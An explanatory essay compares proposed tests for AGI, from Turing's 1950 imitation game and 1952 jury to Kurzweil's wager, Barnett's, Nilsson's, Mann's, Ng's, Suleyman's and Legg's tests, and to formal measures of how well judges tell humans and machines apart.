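# Human-Level Performance on All Tasks and the Indistinguishable Remote Coworker as Tests for AGI

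## The two tests and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with the breadth of human ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Researchers and companies disagree about how to recognise it. One common proposal is to check whether an AI does every task as well as a human. Another is to let people work with the AI online for months and see whether they can tell that it isn't human. This remote coworker test descends from the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. People often treat the two proposals as the same test, assuming that a machine able to do everything a human does would pass for human.

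Several people have described the coworker test as a thought experiment about a firm with ten staff, five humans and five AIs. They never meet in person and work together only through chat, calls and shared files. They do the ordinary work of a small firm, such as writing proposals, chasing late invoices, arguing about deadlines and teaching each other new accounting software. Everyone knows from the start that five of the staff are AIs, but not which five. After six months, each colleague must name the five AIs. Only the humans' answers matter, and because each human can rule themselves out, they choose five names from the other nine. Under the proposal, the five AIs are AGIs if the humans' lists are no more accurate than guesses.

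According to the claim about tasks, an AI that performs every task at the level of a human is an AGI, even if it never works at a firm or passes for a human. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) defend a similar claim in *Position*, which grades AI systems by "levels of AGI". They think that showing a system can perform the required tasks at the required level should be enough to declare it an AGI, however it does the tasks and whether or not anyone has put it to work. But they don't require every task, since their "Competent AGI" only has to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. For each task they count only adults who have the skill, so a machine's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers.

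### What AGI means, and to whom

The strength of the claim about tasks depends on what AGI means. According to Morris and colleagues, the term first appeared in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spread it among computer scientists in the early 2000s.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" means that an AGI could be unable to do some tasks at all. Read literally, "outperform" excludes an AI that exactly equalled humans at every task, although most readers would probably accept a machine that did human-level work at a hundredth of the wage. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported on a new set of principles from OpenAI's chief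 executive, Sam Altman, with less in them about AGI.

Morris and colleagues, a group that includes Legg, summarize his definition of AGI as a machine that can do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". The definition has no economic criterion, and it excludes physical work and feats that only a few people ever manage. Legg has since expanded it into a scale, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports. "Minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks that most humans typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the lower end of the scale. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he criticizes Legg's phrase "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", which he regards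 as a quiet change from how the two of them had discussed the term in public a year before.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, sets a higher bar than either. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) calls it reasonable to define AGI as "AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can". Ng complains that businesses which promise AGI within a few quarters have usually lowered the bar first, and that the confusion does harm by leading some high-school students to avoid whole fields of study they believe AGI will soon make pointless. A fourth definition specifies the kind of human to measure against. *A Definition of AGI*, by researchers from about thirty institutions, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list of abilities from a psychological theory of human cognition.

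Whether the claim about tasks is true depends on the definition of AGI. It follows directly from Ng's definition, at least if the tasks are intellectual ones. Legg's minimal AGI requires less than doing every task. OpenAI's wording requires outperforming humans, whereas human-level performance only means equalling them. An older tradition leaves the claim open to dispute because it requires something besides performance. Goertzel's early description, which the essay *agi (disambiguation)* quotes, required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Someone who accepts that description could watch a machine do every task on the list and still question whether it understood itself.

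### Definitions, tests and evidence

A test is a way to find out whether something is present, and it can be useful without defining what that thing is.

A nurse can test whether a person is alive without a definition of life, which biologists may argue over for years. Breathing unaided is a sufficient test, since anyone who does it is alive, but it isn't a necessary one, because a patient on a ventilator is alive and fails it. Absence of rigor mortis is a necessary test. Every living person passes it, so anyone who fails is dead, but passing settles very little because someone who died ten minutes ago also passes. A light going on in the person's kitchen this morning is only evidence. It makes it more likely that the person is alive, but a timer could have turned it on.

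The breathing example comes from the philosopher Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, where he used it to argue against the many writers who say Turing defined thinking as success in the imitation game. Turing called the game a "criterion" and allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose. On Copeland's reading, success is arguably sufficient for thinking but certainly not necessary.

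The coworker test also makes most sense as a sufficient but not necessary condition for AGI. Colleagues might spot an AI in its first week because it answers at four in the morning or won't make up a childhood, and it could still be an AGI, so failing the test proves little. The test's validity depends on whether something short of an AGI could get through the six months. The task test is more demanding on Ng's definition, which makes doing every intellectual task necessary as well as sufficient, so a single clear failure disqualifies the machine. But an examiner can set only a finite number of tasks, so a good score is evidence of AGI rather than proof, and its strength depends on which tasks were chosen.

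Morris and colleagues argue that passing the Turing test can't be enough for AGI, because large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had already passed some versions of it by 2023. This argument only persuades people who already agree that those models weren't AGIs. Most did, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that same year that the leading models already were, because generality is what matters, so they could accept the test result without contradiction. Morris and colleagues reply that an AGI must also perform reliably, so a model that can write code or do mathematics but often gets it wrong doesn't yet qualify.

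### Asking who did the work, and asking how good it is

The two proposals also differ in what the judge has to decide. In an identification test, the judge decides who or what is human, while in a performance test, the judge decides whether the work is as good as a human's, whoever did it.

Suppose the work is a month's bookkeeping for a small shop. In a performance test, the judge checks the entries against the receipts and compares the number of errors with the number a competent bookkeeper would make. The judge may know that a machine kept the books, though hiding this is fairer. In an identification test, the judge reads the same books, perhaps along with the bookkeeper's messages, and decides whether a person kept them. Flawless books delivered in four seconds would get the top score in the performance test but fail the identification test, because the judge would know immediately that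 a machine kept them.

Turing's game and the firm of ten are identification tests. Ng's own proposal, which uses remote work, is a performance test. So is the "employment test" of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) preferred to the Turing test and two others. Ng's reason for choosing a performance test is that developers today mostly want systems that do economically useful work, and fooling judges is a different skill.

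Both tests need humans, but for different purposes. In a performance test, humans set the standard, which can be a statistic, like the median skilled adult used by Morris and colleagues. An identification test needs actual people among the candidates. Copeland calls such a person the human foil. Without a foil, a judge who correctly identifies the machine has shown very little, because the same judge might have called anybody a machine.

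The firm of ten blurs the line somewhat, because the staff see each other's work and can use it as a clue. A report full of invented figures may point to a machine, though a bad analyst could also have written it. But the staff must still give a verdict on identity at the end. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes what such a verdict measures as "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. An employer might well use the word more loosely, and call an AI a substitute for a bookkeeper if the books were right, even if it was obvious that an AI had kept them.

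### Turing's game of 1950

Turing began with a party game for three people, a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator stays in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. If asked about the length of his hair, he might say that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help because the man can say the same. To hide their voices, the players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter that prints at the far end of a wire), or a go-between repeats them.

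Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman.

That comparison determines how to score the game. If interrogators pick wrongly in 30 out of 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine does well enough if they also pick wrongly in about 30 out of 100 games against it. The error rate doesn't have to reach the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Copeland treats the man–woman game as part of the scoring in this way, and Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) follow him in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They point out that later experimenters have mostly used a 50 per cent benchmark, which Turing never specified.

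Some readers have concluded from the same passage that the machine must pass for a woman, since it replaces a man who was trying to. Copeland thinks this unlikely. Later in the paper Turing gives the woman's part to a man, and when he discussed the game again in 1952, he described the machine as pretending to be a man. In the usual modern version, a judge must say which of two players is the person and which is the machine.

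Turing invented the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?". Answering that question would first require defining "machine" and "think". If common usage settled the definitions, he reasoned, then a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll could settle the answer, which he found absurd. He therefore replaced it with a closely related question expressed in "relatively unambiguous words". Later in the paper, he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

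Turing thought the substitute had merits of its own. It draws a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Typed questions can still cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The players may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration.

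In the paper's specimen answers, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It finds a checkmate in a simple chess ending after 15 seconds. Asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but a machine trying to pass for a person might give a slow, slightly wrong answer like this.

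Turing limited the game to digital computers and asked whether any imaginable one would do well, not whether any computer of 1950 would. In the forecast that people now quote most, he predicted that by about 2000 computers could be programmed to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to store about 10⁹ binary digits (around 125 megabytes), some 6,000 times the 165,000 he gave for the computer then working at Manchester. He also expected that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without being contradicted.

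Turing's 70 per cent figure is a prediction about machines in 2000 and does not set a pass mark. The five minutes are also part of that prediction; he set no time limit for the game itself. Temtsin and colleagues recount that the organisers of a contest on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death treated the prediction as a pass mark. On that basis, they announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test.

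### The jury of 1952

Two years later Turing described a different set-up in a radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC's Third Programme broadcast it on 14 and 23 January, and the BBC estimated that about 100,000 people listened. Turing again refused to define thinking. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that several listeners complained about this afterwards.

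In the radio version, a jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one candidate at a time. The jurors send questions to a distant room and receive typewritten answers. Each jury must judge quite a few times, and the candidate is sometimes a man, so that jurors don't answer "machine" every time without thinking. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury, though Turing gave no figure. He said that jurors should not be experts on machines and could ask anything they liked. A juror may also challenge the candidate, as a barrister would, by saying that it is only pretending to be a man. The machine may use tricks, such as waiting a little before it answers or making spelling mistakes.

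This change of format alters what a pass means. In the three-player game, the judge can compare the machine with a real person in the same sitting, while a juror in the 1952 version has only a general idea of what people are like. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. The juror doesn't know how many machines to expect, and may lean towards calling everyone human or everyone a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that a machine that does well one at a time is one that people easily mistake for a human, but that to show people cannot tell it from a human, it has to do well when judged beside one. The firm of ten follows the 1950 game on both points, with humans and machines side by side and the numbers known in advance. It differs in allowing calls, as Turing deliberately kept voices out of the game.

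Newman remarked during the broadcast that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing replied, "At least 100 years", which means 2052 at the earliest. His earlier forecast for 2000 is consistent with this because it concerned a much easier test, in which the judge had five minutes of conversation and had to be wrong only three times in ten. Staff who spend six months in the same firm can also ask anything, and they can ask the same question in March and again in August and compare the answers.

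## From a short interview to months of employment

In 2014 about a third of the judges mistook Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian schoolboy, for a human. Scientific American called this a shallow victory because the judges had only a few minutes with it. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Judges with more time, or with some idea of how chatbots dodge questions, would probably have recognized it as a machine. Some test designers have therefore lengthened the interview and recruited better judges. Others want to replace the interview with a test of whether the machine can do a job.

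### Two hours with every candidate

In 2002, Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). They needed rules that could settle the bet, but Turing had left much open, including how long the questioning should last and how sophisticated the judges and foils should be. Kurzweil therefore wrote out a full procedure in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

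A committee of three, one for each side and one from the middle ground, chooses three judges and three human foils. The judges mustn't know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and each foil for two hours apiece, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours overall. All four candidates try to seem human, and they may make up their life stories. The foils may not use computers or implants to enhance their intelligence. This probably seemed like a remote concern in 2002, but today the rule stops a foil from asking a chatbot what to say.

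After the interviews, each judge votes on whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes only if at least two of the three judges vote it human and its median rank equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two foils.

Suppose the three judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 2. They rank Ann 4, 4 and 3; Bob 3, 1 and 4; and Carl 1, 2 and 1. The medians are 2 for the computer, 4 for Ann, 3 for Bob and 1 for Carl. The computer has a higher median than only Carl, so it fails, even if two judges voted that it was human.

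The ranking protects against gullible judges. If a panel called everybody human, any machine would pass the vote, but it would still have to rank well against the foils. The vote is needed too, because a very suspicious panel might rank the computer second and still call all four candidates machines.

A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify whether the computer must pass all of them or just one, which could decide the bet. A computer with a one-in-five chance of passing any single trial would have a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three, but less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all three. The committee would have to settle this in the detailed rules it is supposed to write.

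Kapor argued the other side in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002). He too understood the test as a text-only exchange in which the judge may raise any subject. Kurzweil has since continued to insist on a long test. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he recalled Turing as saying that 15 minutes would be enough, and disagreed. (Turing's figure was five minutes, and he gave it as part of a forecast.) Kurzweil wasn't impressed by Goostman either, and expected a long period of dubious claims before any machine really passed.

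### Judges who know what to look for

A two-hour interview may not help a judge who doesn't know what to ask. The organisers of the first contest for the Loebner Prize, a public staging of the Turing test, deliberately chose such judges. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, they advertised in a newspaper, asked for little beyond typing ability, and picked people with "no special expertise in computer science". Ten judges scored ten candidates, six of which were programs. The prize committee had restricted Turing's original game because it realised early on that no program stood a chance in it.

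The researcher Matthew Barnett went in the opposite direction. He first put the Kurzweil–Kapor bet to users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). In autumn 2025, forecasters there gave Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance. Barnett wrote his own test for a second Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022).

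"Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two hours without a break. "Informed" means that every judge and every foil has an expert's understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI while the foils do their best to show they are human. The judges and foils are on the same side, and they lose if the AI passes. The conversation may use media besides text.

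The expert foils matter as much as the expert judges. An ordinary foil who makes small talk is easy to imitate, but one who knows that current models are bad at, for example, keeping track of a made-up board game can suggest playing one, which gives the judge something to compare the machine with. The woman in Turing's party game also had to help the interrogator, but nobody expected her to know what the man would find hard.

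The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20 per cent of the foils. With five foils, 20 per cent is one person, so a judge counts in the AI's favour unless they rank it the least human of the six candidates. If the judges only name the candidate they think is the machine, the AI passes when at least half of them name a person.

This threshold is surprisingly low. If five of ten judges correctly pick out the AI and the other five rank it fifth out of six, the AI passes. Judges who were only guessing would pick it out one time in six, so under Barnett's rule an AI can pass even when judges identify it three times as often as they would by guessing. A pass therefore shows that experts often fail to identify the AI, but it is far from enough to show that they can't tell it from a person.

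The test also gets easier to pass as the number of foils grows. With one foil, at least half the judges must find the AI more human than that person, which is about what an indistinguishable machine would achieve. The required share of judges stays at half with more foils, but such a machine would avoid last place two times in three with two foils and five times in six with five. Kurzweil's computer has to match or beat two foils out of three. Barnett's AI faces much harder interviews than Kurzweil's computer does, but has an easier ranking requirement to meet.

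The creator of an AGI market on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, considered using Barnett's test but wasn't satisfied with it. The market's draft rules treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, because an AI might stay coherent through a two-hour interview and lose coherence soon after. The creator would also disregard a result if the judges identified the AI by its speed or cleverness, since neither shows that the AI lacks an ability.

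Another user asked about an honest AI that always admits to being an AI. The market's creator suggested that the human foils could pretend to be AI versions of themselves. Every candidate would then claim to be a machine, and the judges could only look for things that one candidate could not do. An objector replied that nobody would run such a test and that it would be better to drop the Turing test from the definition.

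### From interviews to jobs

*Beyond the Turing Test* replaces the question "can it think" with "can it hold down a job?" In 2005, Nils Nilsson had already proposed an employment test to replace Turing's. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the passage in which he introduced it. To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans".

Nilsson took sample jobs from an American listing service, including computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. The training they need ranges from almost none to years. Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that nobody could ever automate all those jobs, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

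Nilsson wanted the employment test to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, rather than give a single verdict. A machine that could do 11 of the 22 sample jobs would score 50 per cent. The test has no interview and no fixed length, and it doesn't matter whether anyone takes the machine for a person. Nilsson didn't name a judge, though "acceptably performed" suggests the standard an employer would apply. Testing machines on the jobs themselves avoids a weakness of the interviews, in which a machine can talk well about repairing a small engine without being able to repair one. Nilsson evidently still saw some worth in the Turing test, since Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides list it with the employment test under the heading "How would we know?"

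MIRI ranked the employment test as more demanding than two other tests of practical ability. One is the coffee test, inspired by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's 2007 prediction that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The other is Ben Goertzel's robot college student test, which a robot passes by enrolling at a university, taking classes as humans do and getting its degree. A degree takes years, so this test lasts longer than any test with judges, but the examiners would know that they were marking a robot's papers.

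Only about a third of Nilsson's sample jobs could be done entirely online. Later proposals mostly cover jobs of that kind and leave out ones like roofer's helper. The best known is the "drop-in remote worker", which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. This AI would join a company as a new employee does, going through the usual induction, messaging colleagues on Slack, joining Zoom calls and using the company's software. It could also work alone for weeks to finish a large project.

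Aschenbrenner explains why a few minutes or hours won't show whether an AI can do this. He argues that the chatbots of 2024 were like a clever recruit five minutes into the first morning, who hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. New hires are not much use at that point, but they are quite useful after a month. He also estimates how much thinking a long project takes. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one) and works 40 hours a week, that makes 240,000 tokens in a week and roughly a million in a month. He estimates that the models of the time could produce only hundreds of tokens before they became incoherent, the equivalent of a few minutes' work.

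Aschenbrenner's essay is a forecast, so it specifies no judge or pass mark, but it does offer a practical criterion that a firm should be able to use a drop-in worker without changing its procedures. Weaker models are a lot of trouble to use because the firm has to rearrange its work around them. Aschenbrenner also ties AGI to the automation of practically all cognitive jobs, by which he means all the jobs that people could do remotely. He adds a more personal standard, an AI that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, and complains that others keep lowering the definition of AGI until a really good chatbot qualifies. None of these criteria requires colleagues to mistake the AI for a person.

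Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, likewise uses remote work as the milestone. In The a16z Show's *Amjad Masad & Adam D'Angelo* (2025), he put its automation about five years away, around 2030. This milestone is attractive because it leaves out robotics without restricting the AI to conversation. But it is hard to decide when remote work counts as automated. An AI could take over most of the hours people now spend on it while every firm still kept someone to deal with difficult customers. Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, disagreed with D'Angelo on the show about how close AGI was, and thinks that developers are "brute-forcing intelligence" without understanding it.

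The Manifold market needs a definition of the drop-in worker precise enough for people to bet on. Under its draft rules, an AI that is slower and more expensive than a human doesn't count. One that is slower but much cheaper might, if firms would commonly choose it over hiring a person. One user posted criteria drafted by the chatbot Claude 3.7, including a success rate of at least 90 per cent with no more supervision than an average employee in the same role. The market's creator wanted something simpler and asked, "do bosses hiring for remote positions generally prefer AI to humans?" Under that test, employers' preferences would decide the result instead of an examiner's marking scheme. Whether an AI counted as AGI would also depend partly on wages, since bosses might prefer a mediocre machine if it cost almost nothing.

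### Hiring the machine without knowing it

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also describes a test that relies on an employer's choice, but in this one the employer doesn't know whether the agent is a person or a machine. Mann calls it the economic Turing test and says someone else came up with it. In the interview transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he gives the example of an employer who contracts an agent "for a month or three months on a particular job". If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and "it turns out to be a machine rather than a person", the machine has passed the test for that role.

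Mann would extend the test from one role to a "market basket of jobs", modelled on the fixed basket of goods whose prices statisticians follow to measure inflation. He would count the jobs the machine can pass for, weighting them by money. He suggests a threshold of 50 per cent of the weighted total, though he adds that the exact figure doesn't matter much.

The weighting makes a large difference. In a town with ten lawyers who earn $300,000 each and 100 call-centre workers who earn $30,000 each, each group earns $3 million in total. A machine that can pass only as a lawyer would cover half the town's wages, and so reach the threshold, though lawyers are just 9 per cent of the workers. Nilsson's fraction would score the same machine at one job out of two, even if the lawyers took a pay cut.

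The official page for the interview, Lenny's Podcast's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, presents the test as a way to know when AGI has arrived, but Mann finds AGI a "loaded term" and tends not to use it. He prefers "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society and the economy, which makes it less important whether a machine can do everything. An AI could meet Mann's 50 per cent threshold and be hopeless at the other half of the economy, so passing the test wouldn't make it an AGI by definitions that require the full breadth of human ability.

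It isn't clear whether Mann's test is an identification test. As in a performance test, the employer decides whether the work is worth paying for, without being asked to guess whether the worker is human, and learns the truth afterwards. But the employer will be surprised only if the machine has seemed human for one to three months. Mann doesn't say whether a machine passes if the employer finds out in the second week and still wants to hire it. Taken literally, the test is one this machine has not passed, although its work was good enough to get the job.

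The hiring decision also needs a human baseline. Suppose employers keep 70 per cent of the human contractors they try out. They would then turn down an equally employable machine 30 per cent of the time, and a single job offer would prove little, because many mediocre contractors get one too. A fair version would try the machine with many employers and compare its rate with the humans' rate, much as Turing compared the machine's success with the man's. Mann doesn't include human contractors for comparison, so his employer, like the 1952 juror, has only a general idea to judge by, in this case of what a good recruit is like.

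### A judge who sets the work

Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test in January 2026. The candidate, either a computer or a skilled professional, gets a machine with internet access, a web browser and Zoom but no webcam. A judge designs an experience lasting several days. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with regular feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Unlike in Turing's original test, it can pass even if the judge realises on the first morning which candidate is the computer.

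Ng's test, like Turing's, lets the judge ask for anything, and the judge reveals nothing beforehand. Most AI benchmarks, by contrast, use questions fixed in advance, so developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, and each benchmark covers only a small part of what people can do. The training period also makes advance tuning less useful, because a candidate that has to learn the job during the test can't rely entirely on what it learned before. Ng drops the requirement to pass as human partly because simulated typing errors had helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner contests.

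A few days in a call centre can't show that an AI has the full range of human ability, however well it does. The test's difficulty depends on how many experiences the judges set and how varied they are, and Ng gives no number. It would be extremely hard if the computer had to match a skilled human in every experience a judge could think up, but if one were enough, a good call-centre system would count as an AGI. Ng suggests running the test as a competition and says it would be good if every system failed, because that would reduce some of the hype.

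Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposes a test that needs no judge. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, he suggests giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A lenient judge can't affect the result, but luck can, and most people would fail. Suleyman designed the test for what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between today's AI and AGI, rather than for AGI itself. In autumn 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an AI a 13 per cent chance of passing it before 2030.

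### Months of looking for a failure

Shane Legg starts from a question Ng leaves open, how to cover the whole range of human ability. When asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 what would convince him that a machine had reached human level, Legg replied, "There is no one thing that would do it". In the same conversation, also published by The Cognitive Revolution as *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he explained that this follows from what AGI means. Anyone can write a test for one skill, but testing for generality takes many measurements across all the sorts of cognitive tasks that people can do, together with figures for how well people do them.

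Legg's test therefore has two stages. First the machine has to reach human level on every test in a very large suite. Then people look for a task the suite missed that humans can clearly do and the machine can't. In a later version, which The Decoder reports, teams search for months with access to every detail of the system. If they still can't find such a task, the machine has reached what Legg calls minimal AGI.

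The second stage is there because a fixed suite always has gaps, and it has to be long because failures may be rare. Suppose a machine fails at one in every thousand of the tasks that ordinary people can do. If the searchers picked tasks at random, they would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures in 1,000 tasks and a less than 1 per cent chance of finding none in 5,000. Real searchers should do better because they don't pick at random. For example, someone who can look inside the system and notices that it is slightly unreliable at reading maps will spend the next week testing that skill.

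Legg's searchers know they are dealing with a machine, so they can't count it as a failure when it answers too fast or says it had no childhood. But they have to agree on what does count, because people forget names, miscount things and fall for optical illusions, and no human would get through months of hostile examination without a mistake. For the search to be fair, the searchers have to ignore occasional mistakes and look for a kind of task that people do reliably and the machine doesn't. Even if they find none, other teams or a longer search might.

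*How to benchmark AGI* makes a much stronger claim for adversarial testing. It proposes a contest called the Adversarial Game and argues that a system is an AGI if and only if it can consistently win against human players. The paper also treats earlier attempts to define AGI as special cases of the game. But the argument depends on the paper's own definition of AGI, so it won't persuade anyone who starts from a different one.

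The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and Barnett's test still measure only whether a machine can pass as human. In Mann's test, passing as human is just a condition, and the machine must meet it only until the employer has made an offer. Nilsson, Aschenbrenner, D'Angelo, Ng, Suleyman and Legg have all dropped the requirement. The firm of ten lasts as long as a job and still ends with a vote on who is human, two features that most of the other tests don't combine.

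| Test | What decides the result | Length | Judge | Pass | Must it pass as human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet (2002) | Votes and rankings of how human each candidate seems | Two hours per interview | Three people chosen by a committee | Two of three judges vote it human, and its median rank matches or beats those of two of three foils | Yes |
| Nilsson's employment test (2005) | Whether machines do human jobs acceptably | Not fixed | Not named | All the jobs; the fraction done measures progress | No |
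| Barnett's test (2022) | Ratings of how human each candidate seems | At least two hours | Experts on current AI | Half the judges rate it more human than 20% of the foils | Yes |
| Suleyman's $1 million test | Money earned | A few months | None | $100,000 becomes $1 million | No |
| Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker (2024) | Whether it can do remote jobs without special arrangements | Projects of several weeks | Not named | Practically all jobs that people could do remotely | No |
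| Mann's economic Turing test (2025) | Whether the employer offers it the job | One to three months | An employer who doesn't know | Job offers covering 50% of jobs, weighted by money | Until the offer |
| D'Angelo's milestone (2025) | Whether AI has automated remote work | Not fixed | Not named | No threshold given | No |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test (2026) | Quality of work that the judge sets | Several days | Whoever designs the work | As good as a skilled human | No |
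| Legg's two stages (2023, later extended) | Test scores, then a search for failures | Months for the search | Teams with full access to the system | Human level on the whole suite, and no weak point found | No |

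## What "cannot tell them apart" means over months

At the end of six months in the firm of ten, each human has to pick the five AIs out of nine colleagues. Somebody who guesses will get about three right on average. A judge's score of three is not enough to conclude that the AIs can't be told apart from the humans. She may have missed clues that a sharper colleague would have caught, or she may have a slight ability that a single list of five names is too short to reveal.

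### A judge's advantage over guessing

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of "cannot distinguish" from cryptography and complexity theory. A judge talks to an unknown partner, who is equally likely to be the original or an imitator, and must then say which it was. If the judge is right with probability p, the distinguishing advantage is p − ½. The imitator passes at level ε if this advantage is at most ε. When ε is 0.05, for example, it passes if the judge is right at most 55 per cent of the time.

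The even odds matter because if only one partner in a hundred were a machine, a judge who called everybody human would be right 99 per cent of the time without noticing anything. The advantage also equals half the difference between the rate at which the judge accepts real humans as human and the rate at which the judge accepts machines as human. A trusting judge who accepts 90 per cent of the humans and 80 per cent of the machines has an advantage of 0.05, and so does a suspicious judge who accepts 30 per cent and 20 per cent. This measure therefore removes the problem of bias in Turing's 1952 jury.

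Mitropolsky and colleagues call their test the Generalized Turing Test because no participant has to be human. An agent B must decide whether its partner is another B or a different agent, A, imitating B. They have tried this with nine language models, but the theory covers anything that exchanges messages. Turing's game is the case in which B is a person.

Even if one AI passes for a second AI, and the second passes for a human, the first may not pass for a human. It has fooled only the second AI, and a human judge might notice things that the second AI doesn't. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that this inference does hold under extra conditions. One is that the middle agent, when acting as judge, sometimes tells its partner to imitate the third agent. They don't claim that today's language models behave like this. The conditions are simpler if the same outside judge makes every comparison.

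### Which judge?

An advantage is always measured for a particular judge. *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), an earlier and less formal account of the idea, says that a successful imitator can do everything the judge can do only "to the extent that" the judge can evaluate it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) explicitly includes the judges in a broader definition, which yields the Turing test when humans are chosen as the judges.

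*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers collected answers from people and from OpenAI's GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving irony, deception and misunderstanding. Judges then saw one human answer and one GPT-5 answer to the same story and had to pick out either the AI's or the human's. On a sensitivity scale where guessing scores zero, human judges scored 0.77 when they looked for the AI's answer and only 0.27 when they looked for the human's. GPT-5, judging similar pairs, scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation sorted the answers with 92.5 per cent accuracy.

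Zhao and colleagues distinguish between judges who fail because human and machine answers are too alike to tell apart and judges who fail because they don't use the differences that exist. Their human judges mostly failed for the second reason. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found something similar in social media replies. Software could identify the AI's replies with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy, even after the researchers had tried to make them more human. People often overlook the kind of cues the software used. Most of the models tested were small, so we can infer little from the accuracy figure about the best current ones.

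There is also a limit on how accurate any judge can be, which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives from the total variation distance (TV) between the probabilities of messages from humans and from machines. TV is 0 if humans and machines produce every message with the same probability, and 1 if no message could come from both. If the writer is equally likely to be a human or a machine before the judge reads the message, even the best possible judge errs with probability ½(1 − TV).

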